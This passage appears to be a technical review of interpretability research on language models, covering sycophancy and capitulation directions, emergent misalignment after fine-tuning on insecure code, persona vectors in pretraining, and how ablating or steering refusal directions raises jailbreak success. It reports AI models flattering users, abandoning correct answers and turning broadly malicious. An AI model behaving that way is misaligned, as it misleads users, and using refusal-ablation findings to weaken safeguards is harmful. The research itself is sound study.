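Here h₀ and h are the activations before and during training, P projects onto the ambiguity directions, and λ is the probability the model gives the correct answer.

The researchers compared DART with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that used random directions. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. F1 measures how closely the answers match the reference answers.

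| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

DART with random directions reduced calibration error about 90% as much as DART with the ambiguity directions, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than the random version. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fine-tuning, although the ambiguity directions add some benefit of their own. Confidence in this experiment means token probability. Gains were generally smaller when the models had to state their confidence as a number, and the calibration scores don't measure whether the models' wording became more cautious.

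## Deference to the user

One study ablated a direction for giving in to the user's objections, which is one form of deference. Ablation had an effect in only one of the three models tested, and the effect was much smaller than it is for refusal. The study did not try adding the direction, whereas researchers have added a hedging direction but have not ablated one.

### Capitulation, agreement and praise

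Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The word covers several behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the user does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | Objects to a correct answer | Replaces it with a wrong one |
| Sycophantic agreement | Claims that 18 − 12 = 5 | Repeats the claim, although it can do the sum |
| Opinion sycophancy | Presses an opinion | Drops a neutral position and endorses the opinion |
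| Sycophantic praise | Says anything at all | Flatters the user, whether or not the answer is right |

A deferential tone is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. When Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged OLMo-2 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions, the model opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

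### Two small models without a usable direction

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (September 2026) looked for a linear direction behind capitulation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They asked each model trivia questions and objected to its answers in four ways: plain doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and an appeal to what other people had said. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of exchanges and Llama in 43.1%. They called this a flip, called keeping the answer a hold, and counted separately the cases where a model withdrew its answer without giving another.

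Simply subtracting the average activation for holds from the average for flips could be misleading. If a model flips more often on obscure questions, the difference would partly encode obscurity, a problem that may also affect the hedging direction of Ji and colleagues. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used only questions on which a model had flipped under one objection and held under another. For each such question q, they computed

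d_q = (average activation over flips on q) − (average activation over holds on q)

and averaged d_q over all the matched questions. Whatever the question itself contributes to both averages cancels out. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, after the objection and before the second answer.

This method can easily produce a false positive, as it did in a pilot with 52 exchanges on 13 questions. The direction separated flips from holds with an AUROC of 0.81 on the exchanges used to compute it. On questions left out of the computation, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, so the direction had mostly fitted noise in the small sample.

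For the main test, the authors left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others, and scored the exchanges on the missing question. They had decided in advance that the AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed a threshold based on repeating the procedure with shuffled labels. Qwen scored 0.582, barely above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Neither model met both requirements, so under their own rules the authors did not ablate the directions.

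A failed search is informative only if the method can find a direction that exists. As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to separate prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored a perfect 1.000 in both models. This shows that the procedure isn't broken, but the control is easy because the two kinds of prompt contain visibly different text, so the method might still miss a faint signal. The failed search also tested only for a single direction at one token, so the models may represent capitulation elsewhere or in another form.

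### Eight models and a preset bar

In November, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) extended the search to larger models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, testing eight models on 568 trivia questions. They wrote five versions of each type of objection so that the results would not depend on the wording of four sentences, and published their hypotheses and the 0.70 threshold before collecting any data.

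| Model | AUROC of the direction | Correct answers flipped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

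The positive control again scored 1.000 in every model. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. Every model except the smallest Qwen exceeded its shuffled-label threshold, so most of the small models carry a weak signal.

The sharp line at 7 billion parameters depends partly on the paper's choice of 0.70 as the AUROC threshold. Each direction came from at most 84 matched questions, and the paper gives no margin of error for the AUROC, so Llama 8B's 0.710 may not really differ from 0.70. The three Llama models are also not independent tests of size, since Meta made the two smaller ones by cutting down the 8B model and training them further.

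The matched-question design also doesn't fully separate flipping from the type of objection. Each question met each type only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen 7B flipped more often after plain doubt than after an emotional appeal, so its direction could partly encode the type of objection. Consistent with this, some of the signal appeared in attention heads in the first layer, too early for the model to have computed whether it would give in.

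To check for this, a separate direction was computed for each type of objection, without matching questions. These directions all had positive cosine similarities with the main one. This is somewhat reassuring, but similarities between difference-in-means directions can be high by chance. Lee withdrew a similarity of 0.785 between two such directions after shuffled labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9.

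### Ablating the capitulation direction

The authors then ablated the direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, and tested three models on questions they had not used to find the direction. They compared only questions where a model's first answer was correct both with and without the ablation.

| Model | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
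|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen 7B, flips fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Withdrawals also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model was not simply replacing flips with withdrawals. Neither of the other models showed a clear effect. Qwen 14B had passed the bar for a planned ablation, but the authors postponed it to limit costs. They predict that it would have no effect.

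Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction has to be well above the threshold before ablating it changes behaviour, but three models are limited evidence for this. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the experiment can't show that ablation works less well there than in Qwen 7B. Llama 8B's interval excludes such a fall, but the software used for the ablation made that model repeat itself in 13% of exchanges, with or without the ablation.

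A more serious omission is the lack of a test ablating random directions in Qwen 7B. The negative control was Qwen 1.5B, chosen because its direction had not met the study's criterion, but results from a different model can't show how Qwen 7B responds to an arbitrary disturbance. Even a real effect might come from making the model less sensitive to how the user objects, if the direction partly encodes the type of objection.

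At best, the direction accounts for less than half of the behaviour in one model, whereas ablating the refusal direction almost stopped Llama 3 8B from refusing. The paper does not test whether adding the capitulation direction causes flips.

### Sycophancy in attention heads

A different account had appeared in January 2026. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also studied models that give up correct answers, but they looked inside the attention layers. Each of these layers contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each bring in different information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream, the MLPs and individual heads, and then steered along the probes' directions. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after a challenge:

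| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

A probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma, yet steering the residual stream had little more effect than steering with random directions. Steering selected heads in the middle layers worked better. In Llama it halved the rate, although random directions in those heads produced about a third of that reduction. The influential heads attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt, which suggests one way an objection could affect the second answer.

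In their November study, Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in all eight models and found no clear case of heads carrying a signal that was missing from the residual stream. Qwen 7B had both the most informative heads and the most informative residual stream. In Llama 3.2 3B, which both studies tested, the best head scored only 0.650, no better than the best of many heads could score on shuffled labels.

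These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams gave their probes different tasks. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the second reply, so their direction had to predict what the model would do. The labelled examples from Genadi and colleagues include the second reply. A probe that reads activations after a reply such as "My apologies" can detect that the model has already conceded, which is much easier and could explain the 99.6%.

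The interventions differ as well. Genadi and colleagues steered a set of heads, each along its own direction, while Aamir and Bin Adil ablated one direction from the residual stream and did not intervene on heads, so neither result rules out the other. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to apply both interventions to the same model and questions, using directions read before the second answer.

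### One direction or several

Steering several heads at once suggests that capitulation may not have a single direction, and the case for several directions is stronger for sycophancy as a whole. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, where the model agrees with a user who is right. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour.

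In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), and in the last layers they partly realigned. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first and only later distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one.

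Steering could also change one behaviour with little effect on the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the rate of the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. The separation was weaker for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where the corresponding changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

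The experiment provides limited evidence about reducing sycophancy, for two reasons. First, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim in the main tests, so the researchers made it more sycophantic rather than less. Second, the model could answer the questions correctly, so sycophantic agreement always meant asserting something false, while genuine agreement meant asserting something true. A direction for truth, of the kind that *The Geometry of Truth* describes, could therefore separate the two without representing deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty.

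They also projected out the directions for each behaviour and checked whether the others could still be detected. Detection of the removed behaviour necessarily fell to chance, because of how ablation works mathematically. The more informative result was that praise remained detectable, as did the other kind of agreement in the later layers. The researchers measured only detection in this test, not whether the model stopped showing the removed behaviour.

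Sycophantic agreement may itself include distinct types. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual sycophancy, where a model accepts a false claim it had earlier corrected, with opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral position. They computed a steering vector for each type and tested whether probes trained on one could detect the other.

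| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on factual cases (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma appears to represent opinion and factual sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama largely separates them. The steering results support this. In Llama, the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. Gemma's high similarity would be weak evidence by itself, given Lee's results with shuffled labels, but here the probe and steering results are consistent with it.

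Baez and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama as far as possible without making too many answers unusable. With one vector computed from both types of example, the lowest rates were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. Using the two vectors, with a strength chosen for each, lowered these to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two strengths give more settings to choose from. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, go further and describe sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B as a sum of many sparse-autoencoder features that grow with its intensity.

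A single vector that appears to control sycophancy as a whole is poor evidence of a single mechanism. EleutherAI proved that steering along a difference in means affects every linear formula that predicts the label, so a vector computed from mixed examples can change several behaviours at once.

### What less deference costs

Users who object are sometimes right, so a model that never changes its answer avoids capitulating but can't benefit from corrections. Many tests include only false claims and therefore can't detect this problem. For example, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing deference to invented experts from 96% to 25% in the best case. Every expert in the experiment was wrong, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that had become more careful from one that had become contrary.

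Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, checked what happens when the user is right. They steered models with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, each computed as the difference between a model playing the role and the same model behaving as it does by default. On philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, steering with the vectors for three critical roles reduced the model's preference for the agreeing answer. The average reduction was 68% of that from a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen3 32B. Random vectors also had a sizeable effect in Qwen, so part of the reduction there may not be specific to the roles.

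The researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to test whether steering had simply made it contrary. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. This result is encouraging but limited, because the sample is small, some of the facts were as easy as 2 + 2 = 4, and the AI model that graded the answers was shown which vector had produced each one. An earlier keyword-based scoring had wrongly marked some correct answers as evasive. None of the claims corrected a mistake by the model, so the test shows that Qwen can still affirm a true statement but doesn't show whether it would accept a correction.

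Steering a model away from deference can also reduce its agreement with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering towards disagreement reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed whichever side the user took, and by 14% on correct factual statements. With a neutral prompt, agreement with correct statements fell more, from 100% to 70%, even though the steering was weaker.

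Buchan computed the direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement in general and applied it at layer 8. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers hardly distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement, which may explain why the direction affected both. However, Buchan found that the model represented the two kinds of agreement in different regions of activation space at that layer, although the steering direction overlapped with both about equally.

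Correcting a wrong answer after an objection is a separate ability, and steering against capitulation can badly damage it. Lee computed a direction from correct answers that Qwen3-4B had kept and correct answers it had given up, and added it from the user's challenge onwards. The rate at which the model gave up correct answers fell from 6.1% to 0.0%, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change because the two effects cancelled out.

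The challenge in that experiment was a bare "Are you sure?" with no argument, and the model had to give its new answer at once. Room to reason makes a large difference. Without steering, when replies could run to 1,024 tokens, a challenge led Qwen3-4B to correct 43.2% of its wrong answers and give up 13.6% of its right ones. Lee expresses the net effect on accuracy as

change = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of correct answers given up. Here a was 0.66, so the change was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of about 5.7 percentage points. Preventing this model from changing its mind would have forfeited that gain.

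Under the same formula, a model that flips correct answers and corrects wrong ones at equal rates keeps the same accuracy only if it was right half the time. If it was right more often, objections lower its accuracy because it has more correct answers to lose. This qualifies a finding of the November capitulation study, in which Aamir and Bin Adil call objections roughly neutral for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because those models flip correct answers at about the same rate as they correct wrong ones.

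Lee also found signs that giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones are more distinct when the model has room to reason. A probe trained on whether the model would correct a wrong answer helped to predict whether it would give up a right one, but only when replies were cut short. Lee did not steer Qwen3-4B with long replies, where a direction might reduce capitulation with less effect on corrections. Aamir and Bin Adil tested ablating the direction in Qwen 7B only on answers that were correct to begin with, so it is unknown whether the ablation also makes the model correct fewer wrong answers.

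Other methods of reducing deference have the same trade-off. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections, while models trained to reason about the user's input accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that yielding to unsupported pressure and responding to real evidence rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and that their steering directions point partly the same way, which may explain the trade-off. Removing the overlap between the directions made steering only modestly more selective, and the benefit varied between models.

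The pattern also appears between unsteered models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was therefore a general reluctance to change its answer.

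## Whether training creates the direction or uses one already there

If ablating a direction stops a trained behaviour, training may have created that direction, or it may have connected the behaviour to one the model already had. A direction that predates the training probably served some other purpose, and the model may still use it for that, because later training often leaves older representations in place. For example, fine-tuning that weakens refusal barely changes how a model represents harmfulness. Removing an older direction should therefore disturb more than the trained behaviour. This difference may not always hold, because a model can also come to use a new direction for other purposes. One way to investigate is to compute a direction before the training and test whether the behaviour depends on it afterwards.

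### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have done this for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

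*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reviews an ablation experiment by Soligo and colleagues (2025). They compared a misaligned model with the model it was trained from and used the difference in their mean activations at layer 24 as a direction. Removing this direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 reduced them to 4%. Removing the direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data.

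Different kinds of bad advice therefore lead to much the same direction, which would make sense if it already existed. However, all these models had the same starting point. The direction also came from a model that was already misaligned, so the experiment can't show what the direction did before the fine-tuning.

Nadaf instead looked for the structure before any training on bad advice, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference between the activations reflects who is supposedly speaking. Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, extreme sports and code). The resulting subspaces overlapped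 by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model evidently already had a fairly general representation of a reckless speaker.

Removing a subspace works like ablating a single direction. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then

x′ = x − UUᵀx

Nadaf removed the subspace at different stages and also added it to the original model:

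| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | Reduced by 36% | Increased by 1.6% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Add it to the original model | 0.0% → 45.4% at the highest usable strength | No misalignment with a random vector |

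The first and last rows are good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already present. But the first intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to 0. The ablation may have removed the ability to portray any bad character, and Nadaf ran no general capability tests on this model. A similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), which Nadaf also reviews, is more reassuring. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% after a random ablation, and the model kept the narrow coding skill.

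Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering away from the direction during training can increase misalignment, in one experiment from about 24% to 51%. Subtracting the direction, unlike ablating it, can make the component along it negative, and they suggest that training then compensates by pushing harder the other way.

The existing subspace seems to account for only part of the misalignment (second row of the table). The direction that Soligo and colleagues computed after fine-tuning removed nearly all the misalignment, while the subspace that Nadaf computed before fine-tuning removed about a third. The two experiments used different questions and edited different layers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, fine-tuning may start from an existing structure and extend it along directions that a search before training can't find.

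### Reading from a direction and writing to it

The third row looks puzzling, because removing the same subspace from the weight gradient had no effect. The gradient is the matrix G that tells training how to change a weight matrix W. In its simplest form, each training step is

W ← W − ηG

where η is a small step size. Nadaf replaced G with G − UUᵀG, so no step could change what W writes along the subspace.

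A layer writes to a direction when the output it adds to the residual stream has a component along that direction. A later layer reads from the direction when its output depends on that component. Blocking new writing to the subspace doesn't stop later layers from reading from it, because W may already write there. For an input a, the amount W writes is UᵀWa. The modified gradient keeps UᵀW fixed, but training can still change this amount by changing a.

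Suppose a matrix copies one part of its input to the misalignment direction, and that part is normally 0. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that this part becomes 1, the matrix writes 1 along the misalignment direction, although its own weights haven't changed. The earlier layer can do this by writing only to directions perpendicular to the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from activations deletes the 1 wherever it came from, so later layers can't use it.

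This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' proof that editing the weights can be equivalent to ablating activations. Their edit deletes everything the matrices write along a direction, whereas the modified gradient preserves what they wrote along it before.

Soligo and colleagues had found signs of such an indirect route. They made one model misaligned with a weight change that could write along only one direction. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the difference in means, but by layer 40 the activation changes the two produced had a similarity of 0.42. Later layers seem to have partly converted one signal into the other. Deleting the small overlap from the weight change lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, so writing directly along the difference in means probably contributed too.

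Nadaf's comparison between activations and gradients is imperfect because Nadaf trained two kinds of weight matrix in the gradient experiment and seven in the activation experiment. All the results also come from one model, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing emergent misalignment across open models.

### A direction that training suppresses

Fine-tuning can also produce a behaviour by weakening a direction, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* showed in December 2025. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's features before and after training on bad advice. They had previously studied the features that became more active, several of which represented malicious characters. In the new work, they examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour were related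 to answering questions or giving advice.

Adding back the feature that had fallen the most reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model the researchers tested, and the answers remained coherent. In ordinary conversations, this feature, which they call the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Increasing it made answers clear and practical, while decreasing it made them whimsical.

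Steering with the malicious features, which had risen, could make a model either more or less misaligned. Many of the best assistant features, which had fallen, could restore good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore describes the malicious features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

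Ablation alone can miss half of such a mechanism, because ablating a component that fine-tuning has already pushed close to zero changes almost nothing. Researchers have to add the component back to see that its loss mattered. The autoencoder was also trained on the base version of GPT-4o, before the model was trained as an assistant. This suggests that even the "assistant persona" feature builds on something from pretraining, perhaps the style of instructional web pages, which also activate it strongly.

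### Trait directions during pretraining

Nadaf's subspace came from a chat model, so it could date from pretraining or from the later training as an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched for similar directions in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its pretraining. Because a model at this stage can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, for example, and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do. For each trait (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour), the direction was the difference in means between the two sets of continuations.

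The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, because the method doesn't work until a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates, and humour was still hard to steer at the end.

Two controls make it unlikely that a strong enough push in any direction would have increased the traits. One used random directions of the same length. The other used the same continuations but flipped each label, such as "evil" or "harmless", with probability one half before computing the difference in means. Neither control increased the traits much at any of the five checkpoints tested, while the real directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

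Directions from pretraining also steered the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training inherits these directions and mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The geometry supports a weaker version of this claim, in which the earliest directions are rough precursors of those at the end of pretraining. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so a push along an early direction moves the activation along the final one by only 30% of the push's length. That is still far more than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

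In a second model, Apertus 8B, directions for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. Directions for the other traits generally transferred better. The study tested only steering, so it shows that pretraining produces directions that can evoke a trait in a chat model, but not that the chat model depends on them when it shows the trait unprompted.

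### When sycophancy appears

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy through the later stages of training in three open models. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Many researchers blame the training on pairs for sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage. For opinions, 50% is neutral.

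| Behaviour | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
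| Validates the user or avoids direct criticism | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After pretraining, the models may have capitulated at high rates because they were continuing the text in line with its last statement, not necessarily because they were deferential. They also switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 65% to 73% of cases when the user's objection supported the right one.

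By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), another study of OLMo-3 7B, reports that preference training more than doubled the model's rate of sycophantic agreement. The two studies probably used quite different tests, because all three overall rates in the table were already above 50% after supervised fine-tuning and couldn't have doubled. Sycophancy, which seems to have no single direction, may therefore have no single point of origin either.

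Yang and colleagues also computed a sycophancy direction, but only in the pretrained and final models, so they can't tell whether it appeared at a particular stage in between. They averaged the difference between activations at two possible answers to the same question, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. In the pretrained SmolLM3, steering along this direction already made sycophantic answers more likely, and steering against it made them less likely. In the other two pretrained models, the effect was more uneven between the two steering directions.

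In the final models, adding the direction raised sycophancy in written answers by about 27 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and by 7 in OLMo 3. Random directions changed it by 4 points or less on average. The direction may represent agreement in general, because all 20 test prompts asked the model to agree with something dubious. On multiple-choice questions, part of the direction's effect on SmolLM3 was to push it towards answering "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the statement. The researchers did not ablate this direction, and the published ablation of a capitulation direction had a clear effect in only one of three models.

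Text that has little to do with deference also activates the direction. To help find where the models had learned sycophancy, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring datasets consisted of maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. For SmolLM3, it was a set of summaries, including one of a friendly work email. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often contained named people and cheerful words. Such examples are weak evidence that a dataset teaches sycophancy, but they suggest that ablating the direction could affect much more than how a model treats its users.

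## Why removing one direction changes other behaviours

Ablating a direction can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the behaviour it was chosen for. This could happen in four ways. The direction may overlap with one that represents something else. Setting its component to zero may give activations on ordinary text an abnormal value. A single direction may serve several behaviours. Later layers may spread the change or compensate for it. Experiments directly support the first two explanations. Researchers have also measured compensation in later layers, though hardly at all for refusal. The idea that refusal is one expression of a general caution is still mostly conjecture.

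### Overlap between directions

Let r̂ be the direction to remove and t̂ a unit vector that represents truth. Ablation replaces x with x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx)r̂, so the new component along t̂ is

t̂ᵀx′ = t̂ᵀx − (r̂ᵀx)(t̂ᵀr̂)

The last factor is the cosine between the two directions. If this cosine is 0.3, and the activation has a component of 2 along the truth direction and 10 along the removed one, the truth component becomes 2 − 10 × 0.3 = −1, so it changes sign even though the edit did not use the truth direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, which would change the truth component by only 0.16.

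The side effect grows with the cosine between r̂ and t̂ and with the activation's component along r̂, so it should be larger on prompts that strongly activate the removed direction. Even when the two directions overlap, the model may still be able to tell true statements from false ones. If both kinds of statement have the same component along r̂, both lose the same amount along t̂, and the gap between them stays the same.

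A researcher can test this explanation by subtracting from r̂ its part along t̂ and ablating only what is left. If overlap causes the side effect, the side effect should disappear. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reports such a test, which aimed to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Ablating the difference in means for these false refusals also made the model comply with 46.1% of harmful requests. After the researchers made that direction perpendicular to the one for justified refusals, the figure was 3.1%. But compliance also fell from 100% to 65.6% on one set of harmless requests and from 90.0% to 57.6% on another, because much of the intended effect had also come from the shared part.

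The cosine can also predict the size of a side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, then measured how often simple jailbreaks succeeded. In five models, the more a steering vector pointed away from the refusal direction, the more it weakened refusal, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

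The sycophancy vectors generally had a negative cosine with the refusal direction, so by the formula above, ablating refusal should increase the sycophancy component. Consistent with this, *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal makes models more sycophantic, though the effects of suppressing it on bias and moral judgement varied between models.

A follow-up study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), weakens the case for overlap with the standard refusal direction in particular. Removing that direction from steering vectors in three models undid only 13% to 45% of the average rise in successful jailbreaks. Removing a different direction, found by optimisation, restored refusal almost fully in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it above its original level in two Qwen models. Refusal may have several directions, so a steering vector could interfere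 with one that the standard method misses. But the optimisation also rewarded extra refusal, so its success doesn't show that the learned direction had caused all the damage.

Overlaps as large as 0.3 occur. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, the standard refusal direction has a cosine of 0.68 with a direction for harmful requests and 0.24 with a direction for refusals that refer to the model itself. Ablating either of the latter two directions mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

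No published study appears to report the cosine between a refusal direction and a truth direction, so the 0.3 in the example is only an illustration. The comparison should be possible because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines both kinds of direction and finds that the truth direction persists after post-training.

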